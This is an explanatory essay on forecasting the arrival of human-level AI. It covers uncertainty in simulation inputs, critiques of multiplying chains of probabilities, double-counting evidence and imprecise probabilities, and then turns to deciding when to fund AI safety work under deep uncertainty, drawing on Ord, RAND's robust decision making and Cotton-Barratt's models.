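The forecaster's median estimates are ten doublings (80% interval 5 to 20) and five months per doubling (80% interval 3.3 to 7.5). If both inputs follow lognormal distributions, in which a value below half the median is as likely as one above twice the median, about 47% of simulation runs reach human-level AI by the end of 2030.

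To find out which input matters most, the forecaster can pretend to know each one exactly, in turn, and see how much the range of dates shrinks.

| What the forecaster knows exactly | 80% interval for arrival |
|---|---|
| Neither input | November 2028 to spring 2036 |
| Each doubling takes five months | Early 2029 to spring 2035 |
| AI needs ten more doublings | October 2029 to spring 2033 |

Knowing how far AI has to go would cut the interval by more than half, while knowing the doubling time exactly would barely narrow it. The same is probably true of forecasts based on time horizons, since nobody knows what horizon human-level AI requires.

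The test is reliable only if the forecaster chooses reasonable ranges. A forecaster who is overconfident about an input will give it too narrow a range, and the input will then seem not to matter in the simulation.

### Inputs that move together

The simulation above picks its two inputs independently, which makes the forecast too confident if they are linked. They may be, because an AI that lacks some crucial ability probably needs more doublings and takes longer over each one. With a correlation of 0.7 between the logarithms of the two inputs, the median date stays the same, but the 80% interval widens at both ends, to between mid-2028 and mid-2038.

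Funding, hiring and precautions are correlated, because when people believe human-level AI is close, more money and talent enter the field and more effort goes into slowing it down. A simulation that picks these inputs independently will include many implausible futures, such as one in which AI is transforming research while investors lose interest.

A simulation works better if it picks the common cause first. For example, it can start with how fast AI is improving in 2027 and then choose funding, hiring and the chance of a slowdown to match that pace. The scenario table does this roughly, since funding falls only where feedback is weak. If the forecaster instead treated a slowdown as 20% likely however strong the feedback was, the two strong-feedback rows would have weights of 0.44 and 0.11, and the total for 2030 would be as high as 54%. The difference is small here, but links between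 inputs matter much more when a forecast multiplies many of them.

### Multiplying a long chain of steps

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (2023) breaks the forecast into a series of required steps. Its authors define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all human work, including physical work, at no more than the cost of a person. They gave a 60% chance that the necessary algorithms would exist in time and a 40% chance that someone would find a way for AI to learn faster than people. They gave a 16% chance that running the AI equivalent of one person would cost less than $25 an hour, and a 46% chance that industry would produce enough chips and power. These four probabilities multiply to 1.8%. The remaining steps, including building cheap robots and avoiding a war that causes too much delay, reduced the total to 0.4%.

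Multiplying a long chain of probabilities makes the result very sensitive to small errors in each one. If each of ten steps has a 58% chance, the chance that all ten happen is 0.4%. At 79% per step it is nearly 10%, and at 93% it is 48%. Few people can reliably tell a 79% chance from a 93% chance for events this unusual.

One objection on the essay's forum page is that the steps are positively correlated, so multiplying their probabilities gives too low an answer. The authors agree that the steps are strongly correlated but point out that they estimated each one on the assumption that the earlier ones succeeded. Without that assumption, their figure for chip production would have been far below 46%. This is a good reply, because the probability of A and B is always the probability of A times the probability of B given A, however closely the two are linked.

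A critic in the discussion that followed raised the more serious objection that many of the steps aren't strictly necessary. A student who takes five exams might pass the year if the total score is above average. If the student has an even chance of being above average in each exam, the chance of passing is about 50%, because a good result in one can make up for a bad result in another. If the student had to be above average in all five, the chance would be about 3%, assuming the results were independent. Strength in one of AI's requirements can also make up for weakness in another. Very capable AI could work with clumsy robots, and efficient algorithms would need fewer chips. Conditional probabilities don't fix this, because even correct ones give the chance that every step succeeds, which may be much lower than the chance that AI arrives.

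The critic also argued that a war or a chip shortage would delay AI rather than prevent it, so the forecaster should add up delays instead of multiplying probabilities. The authors replied that their probabilities already accounted for delays. Their figure for war was the chance that no war would push AI past 2043, and they thought most wars wouldn't. But they expected that if AI arrived by 2043, it would arrive late in the period, so even a modest delay could push it past that date.

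The two sides agreed that they disagreed most about how fast AI would improve itself. If AI automates research early, it can help with the algorithms, the chips and the robots, which makes the later steps much easier. METR found that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, which supports the critic on this point but is little evidence about robots. The authors also said they would have given higher probabilities for a looser milestone, such as AI as smart as people. Their 0.4% is for a stricter milestone than human-level AI in cognitive work, so averaging it with forecasts of the latter would be a mistake.

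A forecaster can make an event look unlikely by splitting it into enough stages, an error known as the "multiple-stage fallacy". A simple precaution is to estimate the probability of the whole event directly as well. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* did this in a survey of 42 people about AI catastrophe. Their average answers for six steps multiplied to 18.7%, while their average direct estimate was 23.2%. Among the 14 who called themselves experts, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%. The essay treats the stepwise and direct estimates as broadly consistent, but the stepwise estimate was lower in both groups. When the two estimates differ by a factor of ten or more, the forecaster has probably left out some of the ways the event could happen.

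### Counting the same evidence twice

Forecasts from surveys, forecasting platforms and compute-based models have all moved earlier. These methods are less independent than Sarma and colleagues suggest when they argue that this agreement strengthens the evidence. Survey respondents and platform forecasters both reacted to the release of ChatGPT and its successors, and those systems came from the same growth in compute that compute-based models use as an input. A forecaster who moves the date earlier once for each method will overreact to one underlying trend.

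Investment is another piece of evidence that is easy to count twice, because it already enters the forecast through the growth of compute. The review points out that the technology companies that spend the most on AI often make the boldest predictions, so their forecasts and their spending reinforce each other. Their enormous spending may also reflect a fear that a rival will get there first, not just a belief that human-level AI will arrive early.

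The review therefore advises against averaging forecasts as if they were independent, and suggests grouping them by the forecasters' views of how AI develops. Some forecasters expect today's methods to be enough with more compute, some think AI needs new ideas first, and others expect capable AI soon but a slow effect on the economy. The third group's dates are about adoption, so they don't belong in a forecast of capability. The other two views can become scenarios, each with a single weight rather than one for every forecaster who holds it.

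The scenario table can also lead to counting the same evidence twice. METR's report on Anthropic is a good reason to put more weight on strong feedback. It is a reason to raise the 85% in the top row only if it contains evidence beyond the fact that feedback is strong.

Double counting also happens when forecasters copy one another. A reader who replied to Ord's essay on broad timelines tries to avoid this by publishing probabilities close to their own view, before adjusting much for what other people think.

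### What a median leaves out

The total in the scenario table passes 50% late in 2030, but that median describes some scenarios poorly. Human-level AI will probably arrive by the end of 2028 if feedback is strong and nobody slows down, and it probably won't arrive even by 2035 if feedback is weak and funding falls.

The spread in real forecasts can be even wider. In one set of AI Futures Project forecasts for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), Kokotajlo's 80% interval ran from 2027 to 2195 and Lifland's from 2028 to 2165. Giving the dates at 10%, 50% and 90% takes only a few more words than giving the median. For people unused to statistics, Ord suggests saying that leading forecasters can't rule out its arrival before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040.

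A median can also mislead when a simulation produces probabilities instead of dates. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* gives 1.6% as its best estimate of the risk of catastrophe and says the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%, although multiplying the survey's average answers gives 18.7%. The results differ because the product is low whenever the probability of any one step is low.

Suppose that AI needs two things, and the forecaster thinks each is equally likely to have a 1% or a 99% chance of success. The four equally likely combinations give overall chances of 0.01%, about 1%, about 1% and 98%. The median is 1%, but the average is 25%. Someone who wants to know whether AI will arrive should use 25%, because in one case out of four it almost certainly will. The median is still useful because it shows that most of the probability comes from a single combination, which research might be able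 to confirm or rule out.

### How broad should the distribution be?

Ord argues that when experts keep disagreeing, everyone else should have a broad distribution over arrival dates. Anyone with a narrow one has to believe that equally smart and well-informed people who disagree with them are very unlikely to be closer to the truth, which can't be right if those people are closer half the time. The people who disagree also come from different fields, and no individual can judge all of their evidence.

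Many of the experts' own distributions are broad. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, all forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions had the same lopsided shape and overlapped a good deal. Ord thinks that averaging the three would give a reasonable forecast. His own median for civilisation-changing AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from three to 100 years away.

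One reply is that strong evidence can justify a narrower distribution even if some experts remain unconvinced. The reader who doesn't adjust towards other people's views gives a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. Taking other experts into account makes this person's distribution only slightly wider and its median slightly later.

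How much to adjust the combined estimate depends on whether the experts had made different predictions about the new evidence. Suppose three forecasters give an 80%, 45% and 15% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2030. With equal weights, the average is 47%. Then something happens that they had given chances of 30%, 10% and 3%, respectively. Multiplying each forecaster's weight by the chance they gave this event, then rescaling so the weights add up to 100%, gives new weights of 70%, 23% and 7%. The average rises to 67%, even if none of the three changes their mind, because the forecasters who thought the event more likely now get more weight.

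METR's November report is a harder case because it surprised even forecasters who expected fast progress. That surprise moves the dates earlier, but it is also a reason to widen the ranges, at least for outsiders who haven't seen the redacted evidence.

More discussion may not settle the matter either. Sarma and colleagues describe a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after months of structured debate. That supports Ord's case for breadth, but it doesn't establish where the median should be. Two people could both follow his advice, one with a median of 2030 and the other with a median of 2045.

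### One distribution or a range of them

The 51% in the scenario table depends on weights that nobody can measure. A forecaster can report the range of results from every set of weights that seems reasonable, instead of choosing one set. For example, if the combined weight of the two strong-feedback rows could be anything from 0.35 to 0.75, with the proportions within each pair unchanged, the chance of human-level AI by the end of 2030 ranges from 41% to 61%. Philosophers call a collection of distributions like this a set of probabilities, or imprecise probabilities.

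The range shows how much new evidence could change the estimate, which the single number leaves out. If a 51% estimate is based on thousands of similar cases, one more observation would hardly change it, but if it is based on a guess about feedback, one good experiment could move it by ten points. A range also suits deep uncertainty, where people can't agree on the probabilities but may be able to agree on the limits.

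However, the limits of 0.35 and 0.75 are also judgements, so the forecaster now has two doubtful numbers instead of one. If the limits include every view that some expert holds, the range may run from nearly 0 to nearly 1, which is too wide to be useful. A range is also harder to score afterwards. And a person who has to choose between two actions will often act as if some particular probability were true, without stating it.

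For most purposes it makes sense to publish one central distribution, along with the range that results from changing the most doubtful weights. If the forecaster also publishes the scenarios, a reader who thinks strong feedback is much less likely can change that weight and recalculate the total in a minute.

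## Making decisions when the date is unknown

A ministry deciding on a ten-year research programme needs to know only how likely human-level AI is to arrive before the programme produces results, not the exact date. A programme that starts in 2027 ends around the beginning of 2037. Kokotajlo's forecast from before the November revision gives a 24% chance that AI won't have matched top experts by then, so a programme that would be useless afterwards keeps 24% of its value. On Ord's forecast, which has a median of 2038, it keeps a little over half. To be worth choosing over a quick project that produces results at once, the programme has to be about four times as valuable on Kokotajlo's forecast, or about twice as valuable on Ord's.

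A ministry that planned for a single date would ignore this information. It would cancel the programme if it chose 2030, and assume the programme was certain to finish in time if it chose 2038.

Ord expects some ministers to treat the uncertainty as permission to believe whichever date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who hears that a local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as usual, because the experts also find it credible that the volcano won't erupt. Waiting until the date is clear is no better, because only crude measures will be left by then.

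### Testing plans before forecasting

The usual way to compare plans is to multiply each plan's benefit in every possible future by the probability of that future and add up the results. The total is the plan's expected value. People who disagree about the probabilities will get different totals. Robust decision making, a four-step method that Lempert and others developed at the research organisation RAND, deals with this by starting from the plans.

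1. The people responsible for the decision list their goals, their options and the things they don't know.
2. A computer model calculates how each plan would perform under hundreds or thousands of different sets of assumptions.
3. Analysts look for what the failures have in common.
4. The decision-makers change the plan to deal with those conditions, consider what the changes would cost, and test it again.

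*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how a water agency in southern California used the method. The agency's 2005 plan did not account for climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 cases and counted it as failing if its cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the agency's best estimate. The plan failed in nearly 120 cases. Most failures combined three conditions: less rain, less of that rain reaching underground supplies, and a larger than expected effect of climate change on imported water.

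The agency then considered keeping the same plan but checking every five years whether supply was falling too far behind demand, and correcting the plan if it was. That cut the failures to about 30. Recycling more water and storing more in wet years cut them to 25, so nearly all the improvement came from checking and adjusting.

An AI plan can use the same idea only if warnings come early enough. If a ministry checked every five years, Ord's figures imply a one-in-five chance that transformative AI would arrive before the first check.

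The method can also expose an assumption that determines the answer. In 2007 the US Congress was considering renewing federal terrorism insurance. Two government agencies estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 inputs and found that renewal would save money under almost any other assumption about compensation. A plan for human-level AI could depend just as heavily on the arrival date it assumes.

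### Where the two rules disagree

Suppose the ministry can spend its budget either on urgent safety work with today's models or on training researchers and developing theory. The benefits and probabilities in this table are invented.

| Arrival of human-level AI | Probability | Urgent work | Capacity building | Half on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 30% | 30 | 0 | 21 |
| 2030–2039 | 40% | 20 | 40 | 42 |
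| 2040 or later | 30% | 10 | 80 | 63 |
| Expected value | | 20 | 40 | 42 |

If the ministry can choose only one of the two pure plans, expected value favours capacity building, which scores twice as high as urgent work. But capacity building achieves nothing if AI arrives before 2030, while urgent work produces a benefit of at least 10 in all three periods. If the ministry considers any benefit of at least 10 tolerable, a rule that favours plans with tolerable results in as many periods as possible chooses urgent work.

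Urgent work would have the higher expected value only if the chance of arrival before 2030 exceeded 58%, assuming the two later periods keep their relative probabilities. Ministry officials who disagree about whether that chance is 20% or 50% do not need to resolve the disagreement, because capacity building has the higher expected value either way.

Better still, they can look for another plan, such as splitting the money. The last column shows the results of a split, assuming that half the budget buys 70% of the benefit because the ministry funds the best projects first. The split then gives a tolerable result in every period and has the highest expected value. If half the budget bought only half the benefit, the results would still be tolerable in every period, but the expected value would drop to 30.

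The rule for choosing robust plans has its own weaknesses, because the number of periods in which a plan passes depends on the ministry's standard and on how it divides up the future. If the ministry raised its standard from 10 to 25, capacity building would pass in two periods and urgent work in only one. Splitting "2040 or later" into two periods would give capacity building another pass without any change in the plan or the world.

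In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) raise a general form of this problem. Measuring how wide a range of futures a plan can handle looks much like assigning probabilities to those futures, which deep uncertainty is supposed to rule out, though they think there may be an answer. They also ask what could justify settling for "good enough" instead of aiming for the best, and find some support for it in approval voting. Each future acts like a voter who approves of every plan that would do well enough in that future, and the plan with the most approvals wins.

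Some analysts compare plans by regret, which is how far each falls short of the best plan for a given future. Urgent work could fall 70 short of capacity building if AI comes late, while capacity building could fall at most 30 short of urgent work if AI comes early. Choosing the plan with the smaller maximum regret therefore favours capacity building, even though the "tolerable" rule favours urgent work. Gan uses maximum regret to choose how a company should divide its compute before anyone knows how well safety research will work.

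In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord lists minimising regret as a mistake, by which he means trying to avoid the feeling of regret. People dread discovering that AI has made years of their work pointless, and they think less about the good they would miss if AI came late and they had never started. The formal decision rule for minimising regret counts both losses.

Robustness has several reasonable definitions that can lead to opposite plans, so the method seems better for finding weaknesses in plans and improving them than for making the final choice. Mogensen and Thorstad quote Lempert's group as saying that the method doesn't determine the best strategy.

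### Which work to do first

Some safety work loses value when done too early. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord's 2014 essay on preventing human extinction and similar catastrophes, attributes this mainly to nearsightedness. A researcher who starts decades ahead may work on the wrong danger, or on a problem that others would have solved anyway with better tools. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

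Other work gains from an early start. Correcting a field's direction does more good the sooner it happens, and people who learn a skill early can use it for longer. Ord suggested that an hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred extra hours of work later. Money, trained people and political influence also remain useful if the danger turns out differently than expected. Some research has to start early too, because it has many steps that must happen one after another, though Ord was least sure how much this mattered.

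If AI is decades away, theory and training come first and direct work on particular systems can wait. Direct work makes more sense when AI is close, because there is no time for training to help and researchers have a better idea of which systems they will have to make safe. When surveyed experts gave median dates of 2040 and 2050, Ord recommended spending about a decade mostly on building and steering the field, followed by more direct research. By that schedule, the shift to direct work was due around 2024, even if the expected date had not changed.

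The Global Priorities Project, a research group, proposed turning this reasoning into a model, according to an abstract from the Future of Life Institute. Besides the date, the model would cover the architecture of the first human-level AI and whether a much better system would quickly replace it. The group planned to estimate nearsightedness by checking how well people had predicted what would help with earlier challenges. It then wanted to combine everything into one joint distribution, which matters because the inputs are linked. AI that arrives in 2028 will probably resemble today's models, so work on those models is likely to apply to it, but AI that arrives in 2045 may not resemble them at all.

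### Diminishing returns and neglect

Owen Cotton-Barratt, from the same group, built a simpler model in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). It starts from the fact that nobody knows how much work it will take to make AI safe, which could be a hundred researcher-years or a million. If every order of magnitude is about equally likely, each tenfold increase in total work adds the same chance of success. One more researcher-year then raises that chance ten times as much when the problem will get 100 researcher-years in total as when it will get 1,000.

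If AI comes late, many more people will have had time to work on safety. Only people working now can help if it comes early. Cotton-Barratt compares arrival within 20 years with arrival in the 50 years after that:

**relative value of work for early arrival = ratio of probabilities × ratio of relevance × ratio of neglect**

He asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to compare early arrival with late arrival. Their median estimates were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely, that work done now would be 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that the problem would get a tenth as much total work if AI arrived early. Multiplying 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 gives 3.3, so extra work aimed at early arrival was worth about three times as much as extra work aimed at late arrival.

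This leaves out the way present work attracts future workers. In a second version, Cotton-Barratt assumes that all work grows exponentially, so that adding 1% to the total today keeps it 1% higher forever. The comparison then depends on how much work people have already done on each case. The median estimate was that the late case had received three times as much, which favours work on the early case by a factor of three. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, which still slightly favours the late case.

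Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie between the two versions. The individual estimates varied so widely that the first version gives results from 0.12, using the lowest estimates, to 153, using the highest.

His early period ends in 2035. Someone who now thinks human-level AI is as likely to arrive by then as in the following fifty years would raise the probability ratio to 1, and the two results would become 15 and 3. But early arrival is also less neglected than it was. If it has now received twice as much work as late arrival, the second result falls to 0.5.

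The same reasoning can guide how a whole field divides its researchers between preparing for early and late arrival. Suppose there are 100 researchers, the chance of early arrival is 30%, and returns diminish as in Cotton-Barratt's model. If nobody else will ever join, 30 researchers should prepare for early arrival. If late arrival would give future researchers time to do twice as much work as today's 100, the early case should get 30% of the combined work of 300 researchers, which means 90 of today's researchers. This assumes the future researchers will come anyway. If today's researchers have to recruit and train them, far fewer than 90 should prepare only for early arrival.

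Funders face a similar choice between spending now and investing for later. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a funder who can buy safety research or influence over AI's development. The funder should spend 25–35% of its money each year during the 2020s if the median arrival date is 2030, depending on how hard safety is, and 5–15% if the median is 2050. Cook and Corlouer estimated that actual funders were spending at most 3%. Plans chosen to work under many inputs also favoured faster spending, although most of those inputs were guesses.

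Keeping some money back can still help if the funder gets a warning. In one run, the funder learned a year ahead that AI was coming and spent 20% of its money that year, which raised the modelled chance of success by 56% compared with no warning.

### Ord's advice to hedge

Ord wants governments, academics and charities to put more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least ready then. He thinks people who already work on AI risk may have overdone this and be betting on an early date.

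His own example is writing a book, which takes about five years to plan, publish and have an effect. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving in that time, which would make the book too late. This risk reduces the book's expected value by 20%. A project that would otherwise do ten times as much good as the next best option is clearly still worth doing, and would be even if the loss were 50%.

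The 80% is somewhat too high, because a book's influence doesn't all come in one year. If the influence were spread evenly over years six to fifteen, and the yearly chance of AI's arrival stayed the same, the book would keep about 65% of its value. For someone who gives AI a 50% chance of arriving within five years, it would keep at most half. Ord also accepts that safety work done now is worth more because few people are doing it, and that this can matter more than the chance of finishing too late. He guesses that a person whose best option takes five to ten years to pay off should still choose it about half the time.

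Ord recommends that people hedge as a group by specialising, with some preparing for each plausible period. Those preparing for late arrival should avoid plans that depend on today's leading companies, politicians or technology, all of which could change by 2035.

### The case for planning on early arrival

The reader of Ord's essay who gives even odds of fully automated AI research within five years accepts the broad distribution of arrival dates but thinks most people should still plan for early arrival. The reader argues that early arrival is more dangerous, so there is more risk to reduce, and that useful work is easier to design for a world that has changed little. Work for early arrival also tends to remain useful if AI comes late, whereas work for late arrival is often of little use if AI comes early.

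The ministry's table shows how much the last point matters. If the chance of arrival is 50% before 2030, 30% in the 2030s and 20% later, capacity building still has the higher expected benefit, by 28 to 23. If the original probabilities stay but urgent work transfers perfectly, giving a benefit of 30 whenever AI arrives, capacity building leads by 40 to 30. With both changes, urgent work leads by 30 to 28. On these numbers, concentrating on early arrival is better only if early arrival is more likely than the ministry first assumed and urgent work transfers well.

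Transfer is the more doubtful of the two. Ord points out that there were no large language models nine years ago, so technical work on the systems of that time might be of little use now. The skills and organisations people built then would have stayed useful for longer. Urgent work can also do harm if AI comes late. Another commenter argues that companies such as Anthropic use the possibility of early arrival to justify building more powerful AI themselves, which may bring the date forward.

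The reader's argument is strongest for people who can already affect the next few models, such as safety researchers at AI companies and officials drafting rules for them. It is much weaker for a student who will finish a doctorate in 2031. If that student can't do useful work before then, preparing for AI in 2028 would mean giving up the years in which they could help.
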